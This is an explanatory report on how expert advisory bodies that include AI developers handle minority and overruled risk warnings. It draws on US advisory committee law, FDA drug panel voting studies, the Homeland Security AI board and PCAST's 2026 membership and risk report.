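# How advisory bodies staffed by AI developers handle dissenting risk warnings

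## What an advisory body is and how a warning passes through it

An advisory body is a group of experts that a government, an international organisation or a company appoints to advise it on decisions it makes itself. Whoever appoints the body may follow all, part or none of its advice. In the United States, Congress wrote this arrangement into law in 1972, in an act that is now the United States Code chapter *Federal Advisory Committees* (2023). The chapter makes a committee's function "advisory only" and leaves decisions to the responsible official or agency. It covers any committee, council, panel or task force that the president or a federal agency sets up or uses to obtain advice, with a few exceptions such as groups made up entirely of federal employees.

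Some bodies that advise on artificial intelligence (AI) include AI developers, meaning companies that build advanced AI systems and people who work for them or own a large stake in them. These members know things that few outsiders know, but they also stand to lose if the advice slows or restricts their products. When a member warns of a danger and the others disagree, an outsider can rarely tell whether the others examined the warning and found it weak or set it aside for reasons of their own.

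### Why recipients want advice, and why they want it from developers

*Building Public Trust in Scientific Decision Making through Expert Advisory Committees* (Daval and Kesselheim, 2023) reviews the literature on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines for sale, and identifies four purposes for its advisory committees: information, transparency, credibility and accountability. Information was the earliest purpose. In 1962 Congress told the FDA to check that drugs were effective as well as safe. The agency lacked the staff, so outside panels reviewed more than 4,000 drug formulations between 1966 and 1970. In a well-known case of transparency, two public committee meetings led to the first reports in the popular press linking the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) to heart problems, before the drug left the market in 2004. Credibility and accountability both depend on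 the members' independence. If outsiders with nothing to gain discuss the evidence in public, people have some assurance that neither politicians nor companies steered the result.

With AI developers these purposes pull apart. An engineer from an AI company may supply excellent information and no credibility at all.

There are strong reasons to seat that engineer anyway. Private firms produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). These firms largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mostly receive only the test data the firms choose to share. A committee without anyone from these firms may spend time on a fault that engineers have already fixed, or miss one that only people with internal access have seen. The dissenter may also be a developer,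 since the people closest to a system are often the first to notice its faults.

There are two objections to giving developers seats because of their scarce knowledge. First, when only one member can check a claim, colleagues find it hard to contradict that member, so the knowledge that justifies the seat also gives its holder power. Second, a body can hear from a company without giving it a vote. At the FDA, the drug's manufacturer presents its data and answers questions, and then the committee votes without it. That arrangement works because a manufacturer must submit evidence to the agency before it can sell a drug. AI companies have some legal duties to disclose information, but much weaker ones, and a government that wants to know more may have little to offer in return except a seat on the body.

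### Four kinds of body

Bodies that advise on AI differ in who appoints the members and in what the members can do if nobody listens.

A president, minister or agency head chooses the members of a government advisory committee, which can only make recommendations. One example is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology in the United States.

International scientific panels assess evidence for many governments at once and usually leave policy to them. The United Nations has a panel of forty members, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026. Another expert panel advises the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom the UK government commissioned to chair its *International AI Safety Report*, so a warning from that panel goes first to a fellow scientist.

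A company may also appoint its own council of outsiders, usually academics or clinicians. The company still makes the decisions, as OpenAI states about its own council in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025).

Company board committees are closer to the decision, and some can stop a product. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, along with the full board, has the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed. Such a committee is not strictly advisory, because management cannot reject its decisions, but it is a useful comparison because it shows what a warning can do when the people who hear it can act on it.

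The number of developers on an international panel or company council is a poor measure of their influence. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, finds only four people on the UN panel whose main job is at a big American technology firm. But Oweke, who formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of developing countries, also points out that industry funds much of the world's AI research, and a panel that summarises research inherits any bias this funding creates. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the panel criticises developers for assessing themselves, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers for its own claims about what AI can do. Members of a company council depend on the developer more directly, since even a professor who owns no shares in the company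 needs it for the appointment, briefings and any access to unreleased products.

### Minority warnings and overruled warnings

Suppose a health ministry asks an advisory body of nine experts whether hospitals may let an AI system set drug doses without a doctor's check. Two of them object that the tests included hardly any patients with kidney disease, for whom a wrong dose is most dangerous. The other seven think the tests were good enough, and the body recommends approval. The two objectors have given a minority warning, which is a warning of risk from fewer than half of the members.

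Suppose another ministry asks nine experts whether a chatbot may answer emergency calls. Eight say it fails to recognise strokes. The minister approves it anyway, because the call centres are short of staff. This is an overruled warning, meaning one that most or all of the body made and the recipient did not follow. Daval and Kesselheim list a real example from the FDA. A committee voted eleven to two, with one abstention, against an extended-release form of the opioid hydrocodone, but the agency approved the drug in 2013.

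A minority warning may never reach the recipient, because the member may keep quiet, the chair may cut the discussion short, or the final report may leave the objection out. Finding out what happened to it requires examining the body's membership, discussion, voting and drafting. An overruled warning reaches the recipient with the whole body's support, and the recipient is responsible for what happens next. The remedies therefore differ. A secret ballot might bring more minority warnings into the open, but it would not have helped the eight experts on emergency calls, whose warning was overruled.

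The number of experts on each side is also some evidence of who is right. Eight experts who independently come to share a worry are more credible than two. If all eight read the same test results or work for the same employer, their agreement is much weaker evidence.

### What it means to take a warning seriously

People who lose an argument often feel that nobody listened, and people who win it tend to think that everyone had a fair hearing. Four steps that an outsider can check make the question less a matter of feeling:

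1. A member could raise the warning. The charge, meaning the written question or task that the recipient gives the body, left room for it, and the member had time to speak.
2. Someone recorded it, together with the reasons behind it.
3. The recipient answered it and gave reasons.
4. It changed a decision, wholly or in part. A postponement, an extra test or a narrower permission all count.

Every warning made in good faith deserves the first three steps, but none is automatically entitled to the fourth. A recipient who checks an objection, finds an error in it and publishes the explanation has taken the warning seriously and rejected it. A company may also postpone a release for commercial reasons a week after an adviser urged delay, which will make the warning look influential when it was not. The fourth step is therefore easier to judge over many cases than in one. If dozens of warnings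 have never altered anything, either the dissenters are very poor judges or the recipient is not listening.

Even a well-documented body can handle one step well and another badly. The FDA must publish the transcripts of its committee meetings, but Daval and Kesselheim found that the agency does not routinely explain what it does with the committees' advice.

People also disagree about whether the record should include a vote. In February 2023 Robert Califf, then head of the FDA, told an industry meeting that the agency's advisory committees do not exist to produce "gladiator votes" and that the best advice is not a verdict on whether to approve a drug. *Worst Pills, Best Pills*, a consumer newsletter on drug safety, argued in response that without a vote, the agency or the manufacturer could more easily interpret a long discussion to suit itself. Committee members seem to want votes. *The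 Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees*, from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that 87% of the members who took part gave voting the top score for importance, though only thirty members took part.

### When a recipient should act on a warning

Whether to act on a warning depends on how much harm each choice could do, as well as on how likely the warning is to be right. Suppose a company is about to release an AI system, and waiting for more tests would do 1 unit of harm, in money or any other common measure. One adviser fears a fault that would do 50 units of harm and that the tests would catch. If the adviser has a 10% chance of being right, the expected harm of going ahead is 0.10 × 50 = 5 units, five times the harm of waiting. The company should wait, even though the adviser is probably wrong.

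More generally, waiting is better when *p* × *H* > *C*, where *p* is the probability that the warning is right, *H* is the harm and *C* is the loss from delay. Here the break-even probability is 1/50, or 2%. At 1%, the expected harm is 0.5 units, so the company should release. It should also release at 10% if the extra tests would find the fault only one time in ten, because the delay would then avert only 0.5 units of expected harm.

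In the original example, nine in ten such delays will look wasteful afterwards, so the outcome of a single warning is poor evidence of how well the body handled it. If the adviser puts the probability at 10% and the rest of the body puts it at 1%, the decision depends on that difference, which an eight-to-one vote does not show. The recipient needs the members' reasons and, where they can give them, their probability estimates.

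Waiting after every warning does more harm than good if false alarms are frequent enough. Suppose a company loses 1 unit each time it waits, and waiting prevents a loss of 50 units when the warning is right. If one warning in ten is right, the company loses 10 units through delays for every 50 it saves, but if only one in a hundred is right, it loses 100 units to save the same 50.

A run of false alarms should also lower the company's trust in the next warning, though perhaps slowly. Suppose the company cannot tell whether its adviser is a good judge, whose warnings prove right 19% of the time, or an alarmist, whose warnings prove right 1% of the time. If it considers the two equally likely, the chance that a warning is right is 10%, the figure used above. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, ten false alarms in a row lower that chance to about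 3% for the next warning. Waiting is still the better choice at that point. The chance drops below 2% only after the fifteenth false alarm. This calculation assumes that the company learns which alarms were false, but it can easily mistake a warning about a fault that has not yet appeared for a false alarm.

The calculation also depends on whose losses are counted. If the company would bear only 5 of the 50 units of harm and the public the rest, a 10% chance of harm gives the company an expected loss of 0.5 units from release, and it should go ahead if it considers only its own interests. Two honest people who accept the same 10% estimate can therefore give opposite advice if one counts only the company's losses and the other counts everyone's.

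### The FDA's drug committees

Most of the evidence on how expert bodies treat dissent comes from the committees that advise the FDA on medicines. According to Daval and Kesselheim, the agency had 34 standing committees in 2023, 18 of them for human drugs. A committee ordinarily has nine standing members, including the chair. Members include physicians, statisticians and other scientists, as well as representatives of consumers, patients and industry. According to the FDA, members of the drug committees serve for up to four years, and the industry member has no vote. At a typical meeting, the manufacturer and FDA staff present the evidence, and members of the public have an hour to speak. The committee then discusses and votes on questions written by FDA staff, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Voting is simultaneous and electronic. The FDA is not bound by the result but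 says it generally follows it. Because the votes and transcripts are public, researchers can compare members' votes with their financial interests, the agency's subsequent decisions and how the drugs later fared.

The FDA asks for this advice less often than it did. Committees had reviewed 59% of the new drugs it approved in 2011, but only 6% of those it approved in 2021. Committees still vote, and some votes are close. In July 2026 a panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides (short chains of amino acids) despite a lack of substantive evidence that they are safe and effective, as Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*. Drug committees have an easier task than most AI bodies because they examine a single product with a stated use, usually with clinical trials to draw on. Their record is therefore a better guide to how experts behave on a committee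 than to how often a lone warning about AI will turn out to be right.

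## Who gets a seat and who sets the question

The choice of members and the wording of a committee's charge can defeat a warning before the first meeting. If no member shares the concern, nobody will raise it. If the charge leaves the subject out, the chair can cut off a member who raises it. The official who will receive the advice often chooses the members and writes the charge, so an official with firm views can get agreeable advice without pressuring anyone.

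### What US law requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act, the 1972 law that makes US committees advisory only, also limits this power. At the time, many committees met behind closed doors, and critics inside and outside Congress complained that they duplicated one another's work and neglected the public interest. The United States Code requires a committee to have a clearly defined purpose and a membership "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions the committee is to perform. The National Academies' *Science and Technology in the National Interest* (2005) notes that there must also be some assurance that neither the appointing authority nor any special interest will inappropriately influence the advice.

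Congress wrote these rules for committees it creates by law. Under the Act, the president and agency heads must also follow them so far as they apply.

The rules on openness are more concrete. Committees must announce their meetings in the *Federal Register* (the government's daily journal), hold them in public and let the public inspect their records, according to the federal trial court in Washington in *Nat. Anti-Hunger Coalition v. Executive Committee* (1983). There are exceptions, such as for classified matters.

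Anyone can check whether a meeting was open, but balance is harder to check because the Act does not define which points of view count. A council with a chipmaker, a cloud company and a social network represents three industries, but its members may all hold the same opinion on whether AI is dangerous. In 2004 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the official guidance on managing committees did not address what information would help an agency assess candidates' points of view. An agency could consider a committee balanced after looking only at its members' professions and home states.

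Brown, in *Fairly Balanced*, objects to proposals to choose the best scientists and ignore their opinions, because this treats political questions as if science could settle them. The objection is persuasive for AI because engineers can estimate the chance that a system will help someone attack a power grid, but how large a chance the public should accept is a question of values. If a committee's engineers all answer that question the same way, it lacks other views on it, however excellent they are as engineers.

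### How courts treat balance

Courts have seldom forced an agency to change a committee's membership. The 1983 case concerned a group of business leaders whom President Reagan had asked to find savings in federal spending. An anti-hunger group sued because cuts to food programmes would hurt people who had no voice on the committee. The court rejected its claim that the membership was unbalanced, reasoning that the committee's task was to apply private-sector management skills to government and that business executives suited that task. This reasoning gives whoever writes a committee's charge a second advantage, because a narrow function can justify a narrow membership if the law measures balance against function.

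Six years later, the judges on an appeals court panel disagreed about whether courts should review balance at all. In *Public Citizen v. National Advisory Committee on Microbiological Criteria for Foods*, a consumer group complained that a food safety committee had industry members but no consumer advocates. One of the three judges thought the law left the matter to the agency. Another found no support for that view in the Act or earlier cases. The third thought courts could review balance but found this committee balanced enough, so the consumer group lost. The question was still unsettled decades after Congress passed the law, and Walters proposed a new approach to it in *The Justiciability of Fair Balance Under the Federal Advisory Committee Act*. According to *Twisted Advice*, a report by CSPI, a consumer group that campaigns on the issue, officials adhered to the law "casually" and sometimes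 allowed the industries they regulate too much influence.

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines and appointed new ones. Doctors' organisations sued. The court found that the new committee was not fairly balanced and that the plaintiffs would probably win on this point (Georgetown CCF, *Court order presses pause on new ACIP committee*, 2026). On 16 March 2026 the judge suspended 13 appointments and every vote the new committee had cast (AAI, *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul*, 2026). The order was preliminary, and the government appealed. The parties also disputed whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act still applied to the committee after a 2025 Supreme Court decision.

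It would be hard to repeat that victory against a committee on AI. A plaintiff must show a concrete injury, and the doctors' organisations had lost their places in the vaccine committee's working groups. Its recommendations also have direct legal effects. As the government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) explains, insurers must cover the vaccines that the committee recommends. A report on AI risk obliges nobody to do anything, so a critic who thinks its authors are one-sided may struggle to show any injury.

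### Bodies outside the Act

Many bodies that advise on AI do not have to meet even these requirements. The Act covers advice to the US federal government, so it does not apply to the United Nations panel, the experts behind the *International AI Safety Report* or a company's own council.

A president can also hear from developers without a committee. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump had lunch at the White House on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, among others. Executives who each give their own opinion at such a meeting are not an advisory committee under the government's rules, so nobody has to balance the guest list or publish minutes.

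Subcommittees that report only to their parent committee can usually meet in private, which leaves another gap. The parent committee must discuss their work in public before adopting it, but a warning that a subcommittee has already dropped may not come up.

### The Homeland Security board

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board of 22 members. *Sam Altman, Jensen Huang, and more join the federal AI safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Alphabet and Jensen Huang of Nvidia joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was also a member, as were the heads of an airline and a defence company, the governor of Maryland, the mayor of Seattle, civil rights leaders and academics. The board advised the department's secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, who also chaired it.

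President Biden had ordered the department to create the board under a law that lets the secretary exempt advisory committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The board was to recommend ways to improve "security, resilience, and incident response" where critical infrastructure, such as power grids and transport, uses AI. Morris adds that it was to meet in May and then quarterly.

Critics objected that companies selling AI had too much say on a board responsible for its safety. The board also included civil rights leaders and academics, but unlike the company heads, they could not inspect an unreleased model. Because the board's mandate focused on infrastructure, a member who feared that AI would help create a biological weapon or escape its developer's control had to present the danger as a threat to infrastructure or raise it elsewhere.

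In November 2024 the department published a framework it had written with the board. It set out voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, public bodies and civil society. Among other things, it advised developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Developers on the board had therefore endorsed a real safety measure, though they could ignore it without penalty. Because the framework is a joint text with no recorded votes, readers cannot tell whether any member had asked for something stronger.

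The board lasted about nine months. On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. Riddle (2026) reported in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that by August 2026 the administration had removed hundreds of science advisers from across the federal government. Officials who can appoint advisers can usually also remove them, and members who want to stay have reason to keep that in mind.

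### The president's science council

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, or PCAST, is the most prominent body now advising the US government on AI risk. Trump re-established it in January 2025 by an order published in the Federal Register (2025). It can have up to 24 members, and those from outside government must have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation". The White House promised leading figures from industry, academia and government in *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025).

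On 25 March 2026 the president appointed the first 13 members of PCAST. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) lists their jobs. Twelve are executives or investors. Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and Sergey Brin co-founded Google, and both companies build advanced AI systems. Five more come from companies that supply AI chips, servers or data centres: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Michael Dell of Dell Technologies, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. Marc Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. At least eight of the 13 therefore have money at stake in the growth of AI. Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy companies, David Friedberg used to run an agricultural technology company, and Fred Ehrsam co-founded a cryptocurrency exchange. The only academic is John Martinis, a quantum physicist.

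University scientists held about half the council's seats in Trump's first term. Under Biden they held 19 of 28, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*. Taylor notes that industry members used to be mostly technical leaders, such as heads of research, and that only two chief executives sat on the first-term council. Chief executives answer to shareholders for sales and are less likely than heads of research to have read the test results.

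These numbers do not show that the earlier councils were better at hearing warnings about AI. A professor of astronomy may know little about AI, and Martinis's Nobel Prize is for work on quantum mechanics. Still, a council with members from many fields is more likely to include someone who neither sells AI nor depends on those who do.

The council's co-chairs are David Sacks, a venture capitalist, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters reported that Sacks left his post as the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in March 2026 but stayed on the council. In a post about the new members, Sacks wrote that the council would make recommendations to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. The founding order calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". A warning may be compatible with that aim, since a serious accident could set American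 companies back, but a member who recommends slowing down has to argue against the council's stated purpose.

### The risk report

In October 2026 a new task force asked the council to evaluate AI risk. Trump had just created the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Four government officials lead it, with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as chair. On 15 October it adopted its charter and agreed to commission the report from PCAST. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the three areas the report is to cover: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability".

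The task force has until 12 February 2027, a period of 120 days, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that its leaders told AI companies they would not tolerate late notification of incidents or a failure to take responsibility. But the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

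The council had published no finished report by early December 2026, and there was no news of further appointments. In late October the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026) still referred to "the first members". The founding order has no rules on voting, minority opinions or disagreements among members, and leaves these matters to the co-chairs or to the council's own practice.

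The people who draft the report may matter as much as the 13 members. Subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, and staff at a federally funded research centre largely prepare its reports, according to Scientific American. This could help a dissenter, because professional staff may investigate a warning that busy executives would overlook. But the warning could also go unnoticed in a draft that few members read closely.

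Outsiders have only limited ways to find out which happens. The order provides for the Federal Advisory Committee Act "insofar as" it may apply, and an earlier council followed the Act's openness rules. The Department of Energy's public notice *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* announced a five-hour meeting in July 2024 that anyone could watch online. The present council has already drawn complaints from Congress, and Foushee's *Letter to Restore STEM Research Funding, Provide Transparency on PCAST* asked the administration for more information about it.

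### Which developers have seats

Developers disagree about the danger. In September 2026 Amodei called for the leading companies to slow AI development, and Altman and Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, wanted to let safety measures catch up. That month OpenAI halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. Rugaber and colleagues reported that Huang and Zuckerberg played down the fear of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for the safety of its own products.

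Huang and Zuckerberg are on PCAST, and the other three are not. *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* (Goldman, 2026) noted that the names the president announced did not include Altman, Musk or anyone from Microsoft. Altman, Amodei and Huang had all sat on the Homeland Security board. Replacing Huang and Zuckerberg with Altman and Amodei would keep the number of technology executives on the council the same but add two people who have publicly asked for more caution, a difference that a count of developers would miss.

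The president may not have chosen the members for their views on risk. The appointments came six months before these statements, and a random draw of two of the five names would produce Huang and Zuckerberg one time in ten. Old quarrels, business ties and friendships could all explain the list. Whatever the reason, the council that is to assess "model control" lacks the three executives who had most recently asked for time to improve it.

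Commercial interests can also differ between companies. Nvidia sells chips, so a slowdown in AI development would probably reduce its sales. An AI company that calls for a general slowdown may sincerely fear an accident, but it may also hope that a pause will protect its lead. Members from both kinds of company would at least have reason to test each other's claims.

### The arithmetic of 13 seats

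The pool from which members come affects how likely a dissenter is to have an ally. Suppose a president fills 13 seats at random from a large pool of candidates, and a share *q* of the pool has a particular worry about AI. The chance that none of the 13 has the worry is (1 − *q*)¹³. The chance that exactly one has it is 13 × *q* × (1 − *q*)¹², because that member could be in any of the 13 seats. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that at least two have it, which matters because a dissenter with even one ally finds it easier to speak.

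| Share of the pool with the worry | No such member | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 35% | 14% |
| 10% | 25% | 37% | 38% |
| 20% | 5% | 18% | 77% |

If one candidate in five has the worry, the council will probably include at least two people who can raise it. If one in twenty has it, the council will more likely than not include nobody who does. The members would then honestly and unanimously report that they see no such problem. Their unanimity would be weak evidence against the worry, because a council drawn from that pool would often be unanimous even if the worry were correct.

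The candidate pool can differ from the profession. Suppose that 20% of all AI experts have the worry but only 5% of technology executives do. A president who chooses only executives for the council cuts the chance of at least two worried members from 77% to 14%, without asking any candidate about risk.

Presidents choose people they know or admire, and those people tend to resemble one another, so real appointments are not random draws. Kenny Evans, a specialist in science policy, told Scientific American that PCAST's membership has historically reflected the president's priorities. Such clustering matters even if the average share of worried members stays the same. If a president is equally likely to draw all 13 members from a cautious circle, where 35% have the worry, or from a confident one, where 5% do, the average is still 20%. But the chance of at least two worried members is now about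 55%, because the cautious circle almost always supplies them and the confident one rarely does.

Later appointments could correct an imbalance among the first members. By Evans's count, the president could add 11 members to PCAST. If the first 13 came from the pool in which 5% are worried and the next 11 from the pool in which 20% are, the chance of at least two worried members would rise from 14% to about 80%. The new members would need to join before the council settles the report's conclusions.

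### The case for industry seats

None of this is a reason to exclude developers from the council. Amodei, Altman and Musk all run AI companies, so a rule against developers would have excluded people who gave some of the most prominent warnings of 2026. The government would also have to find another source of information. Its own centre for testing AI is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A committee of outsiders could not easily rely on it to check companies' claims.

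Chief executives can also act on what they hear. If a member of PCAST persuades Zuckerberg that a safeguard is too weak, Meta can change it within days, long before any law could require it to. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) argues that self-regulation by the AI industry can be effective, but that safety and public trust require the government and other parties to take part. On that view, a seat is partly a way to secure cooperation, because companies that helped write a recommendation will find it harder to call it unworkable.

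These are good reasons for some industry seats, but they call for different people. The council should seat an engineer or a head of research if it needs technical knowledge, as earlier councils did, and a chief executive if it needs a company's commitment. Neither reason requires 12 of the 13 seats, because each additional executive from a similar business adds less information than the last and takes a seat from someone with a different kind of knowledge.

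### How a charge can exclude a warning

Even a well-balanced body can discuss only what its charge allows or what its chair lets members add, and a charge that asks how to do something usually leaves out whether to do it. Suppose the minister in the earlier example had asked the nine experts which of two chatbots answers emergency calls more quickly, instead of whether a chatbot may answer them at all. The experts might name the faster one. Their worry about missed strokes would be outside the charge, and the minister could truthfully announce that they had made a recommendation.

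The charge to PCAST is broader than that. It includes evaluating risk, including some of the most serious dangers. "Model control and accountability" could cover AI systems that disobey their developers, the main subject of the recent warnings. But the phrase could also mean something narrower, such as who may have access to a powerful model and who pays when it causes damage. The co-chairs can settle the meaning by choosing which experts to invite.

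Other worries do not fit any of the three areas. A member who thinks that chatbots harm teenagers, or that AI will put millions of people out of work, would have trouble finding a chapter for the argument. The member could try to raise these subjects separately, because PCAST's founding order allows the council to advise the president on science and technology generally, including matters that affect American workers. The order also directs the council to respond to requests from the president or the co-chairs, but it gives an ordinary member no right to put a subject on the agenda.

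Advisers can be discouraged from proposing certain remedies as well as from raising certain risks. On the day of the September lunch, Trump promised that he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. PCAST's members can still recommend a compulsory slowdown, but they know that he has already rejected the idea. Some may decide to use their influence to seek a smaller measure that he might accept. The report might then describe a grave danger but recommend only a modest response, and readers could easily conclude that the members consider the danger modest too.

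The 120-day deadline narrows the charge further, because a council can review existing evidence in that time but can hardly commission a long series of new tests. That favours risks with a record of incidents over risks nobody has looked for. But the incident records may not reach the council. According to Stan, the task force is building its own system, under the defence official Emil Michael, for companies to report breaches and other problems. Unless Michael's group shares those reports, PCAST will have to judge "model control" from published cases and what its members choose to reveal.

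A narrow charge can still be the right choice. A body that tries to assess every danger of AI in four months may produce a long list of worries that no official can act on, and a focused question makes an evasive answer easier to spot. A committee on biological weapons also has good reason to leave unemployment to economists. But a subject can be missed when each body assumes that another is covering it. One simple precaution is to end the charge with an open question, such as which serious risks it has left out. The members may have no answer, but a member with a warning would have a place to raise it, and the recipient could not dismiss it as out of scope.

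## Do members with financial ties vote differently?

A doctor who earns fees from a drug company has a reason to vote for its drug, and may act on it without noticing. Researchers can use the FDA's public records to compare the votes of advisory committee members with and without financial ties. These ties are the pay, shares, grants or fees that link a member to a company with a stake in the advice. A no vote is roughly a warning that the drug is too dangerous for the good it does, or that it may not work.

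Most comparisons have found only a small difference in voting between members with and without financial ties, or no difference distinguishable from chance. The clearest exception is members who worked closely with the drug's maker and with none of its competitors.

### From one famous vote to four years of meetings

In 2005 an FDA panel considered whether three related painkillers were safe enough to sell. Ten of its members had ties to the industry. According to Columbia Journalism Review, those ten voted 9 to 1 both to keep Bextra on the market and to let Vioxx return. The other members voted 12 to 8 to withdraw Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx's return, so the ten members' votes reversed both results. Their votes did not change the result for the third drug, Celebrex, which only one person on the whole panel wanted to withdraw.

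*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the transcripts of 221 drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a financial tie at 73% of the meetings. Only 76 meetings included a suitable yes-or-no vote on a particular drug. The study then excluded meetings where everyone agreed or nobody had a tie, because they couldn't show whether members with ties vote differently, leaving 23.

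The study compared members with and without ties inside each meeting, then combined the results. This is a good design because everyone in a comparison had heard the same evidence about the same drug. Members with any tie were 10% more likely to vote for the drug. Members with ties to a competitor were 20% more likely, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) of 12% to 28%. Only 11 meetings were usable for ties to the drug's own maker, and the interval, from 61% less likely to 39% more likely, is too wide to be useful.

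Ties to competitors were associated with yes votes, which is odd because a new drug can take sales from its competitors. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out the more serious ties to makers and let more of the competitor ties through. They also suggest that any tie may reflect a favourable attitude to industry. If the second explanation is right, the money would not be causing the votes, and a member who gave up every consulting contract would still vote the same way.

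The researchers also recounted each vote without the members who had ties. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8. Some of that change is automatic, because removing two members from a 10–0 vote reduces the margin to 8–0 whether or not they were biased. The recount did not reverse the result at any meeting. (The painkiller panel met after the study period, and the FDA did not class it as a meeting about a specific product.) In *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH* (2024), Lurie described the relationship he had found as "small".

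### Ties to one company and ties to several

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members whose only ties were to the drug's maker from members with ties to both the maker and its competitors. Members tied only to the maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour that members with no ties had. For members tied to both, the odds were 1.16 times as high, a difference that could be due to chance.

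The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. If a member without ties has a 50% chance of voting yes, the odds are 1. Multiplying them by 1.49 gives odds of 1.49, which is a probability of 1.49/2.49, or about 60%.

Ties to several companies might cancel out. If approval would help one client and hurt another, a consultant has no clear financial reason to vote either way. A consultant with five clients can also risk annoying one of them. But cancellation cannot explain everything Pham-Kanter found. Members who had received honoraria (fees for talks and similar work) from both sides had lower odds of voting for the drug than members with no ties, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*. If opposing interests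 had cancelled out, the two groups would have had similar odds. Perhaps companies on all sides hire the most knowledgeable specialists, and these specialists are harder to impress.

The difference between members with ties to one company and those with ties to several could also be due to chance. The 95% intervals, calculated from the published p-values, overlap heavily, at roughly 1.0 to 2.1 for members tied only to the maker and 0.8 to 1.8 for members tied to both sides.

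In Pham-Kanter's most striking result, members who sat on an advisory board for the drug's maker and for no other company in the market had an odds ratio of 4.97, which would raise a 50% chance of a yes vote to about 83%. By the same rough method, the interval for the odds ratio runs from about 1.6 to 15, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain. AJMC reported that she gave a similar figure at a later conference, a rise from 50% to 85%, for members who advised the maker or had a financial or ownership stake in it.

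Someone who helps a company plan its products may come to share its hopes for them. The company may also invite doctors who already admire its work, in which case their admiration would explain both the board seat and the vote. Either way, the seat helps predict the vote, so an official choosing a committee would want to know about it. The distinction matters more to someone designing a rule, because a ban on fees would change the votes only if the fees were causing them.

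### Studies that found no tilt

Joseph Golec and James Cooper led a study of 5,719 votes on 416 drugs, *FDA Advisory Committees* (Searle Civil Justice Institute, 2013). Experts with financial ties voted for approval 64.2% of the time, compared with 62.6% for experts without ties, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Removing every member with a tie would have changed five results, some in the drug's favour and some against it.

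The study used a very broad definition of a tie. If a drug company gave money to a university, a cancer researcher there counted as tied to the company even if none of the money went to cancer research. Between 2002 and 2012, 89% of the ties involved a competitor and only about a quarter involved the drug's maker. If only close, exclusive ties to the maker affect votes, the effect would be mostly hidden in this sample. The institute looked at ties to makers separately and found the same approval rate as for competitor ties, but some of the members with ties to makers also had ties to competitors.

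The people who ran these studies had interests too. The institute's board of overseers, which reviews its work, included senior lawyers from the drug companies Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. Lurie's 2006 study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. Each organisation published the kind of result its supporters would have wanted. That is a reason to check the methods, which both described in detail. However, the two results are close.

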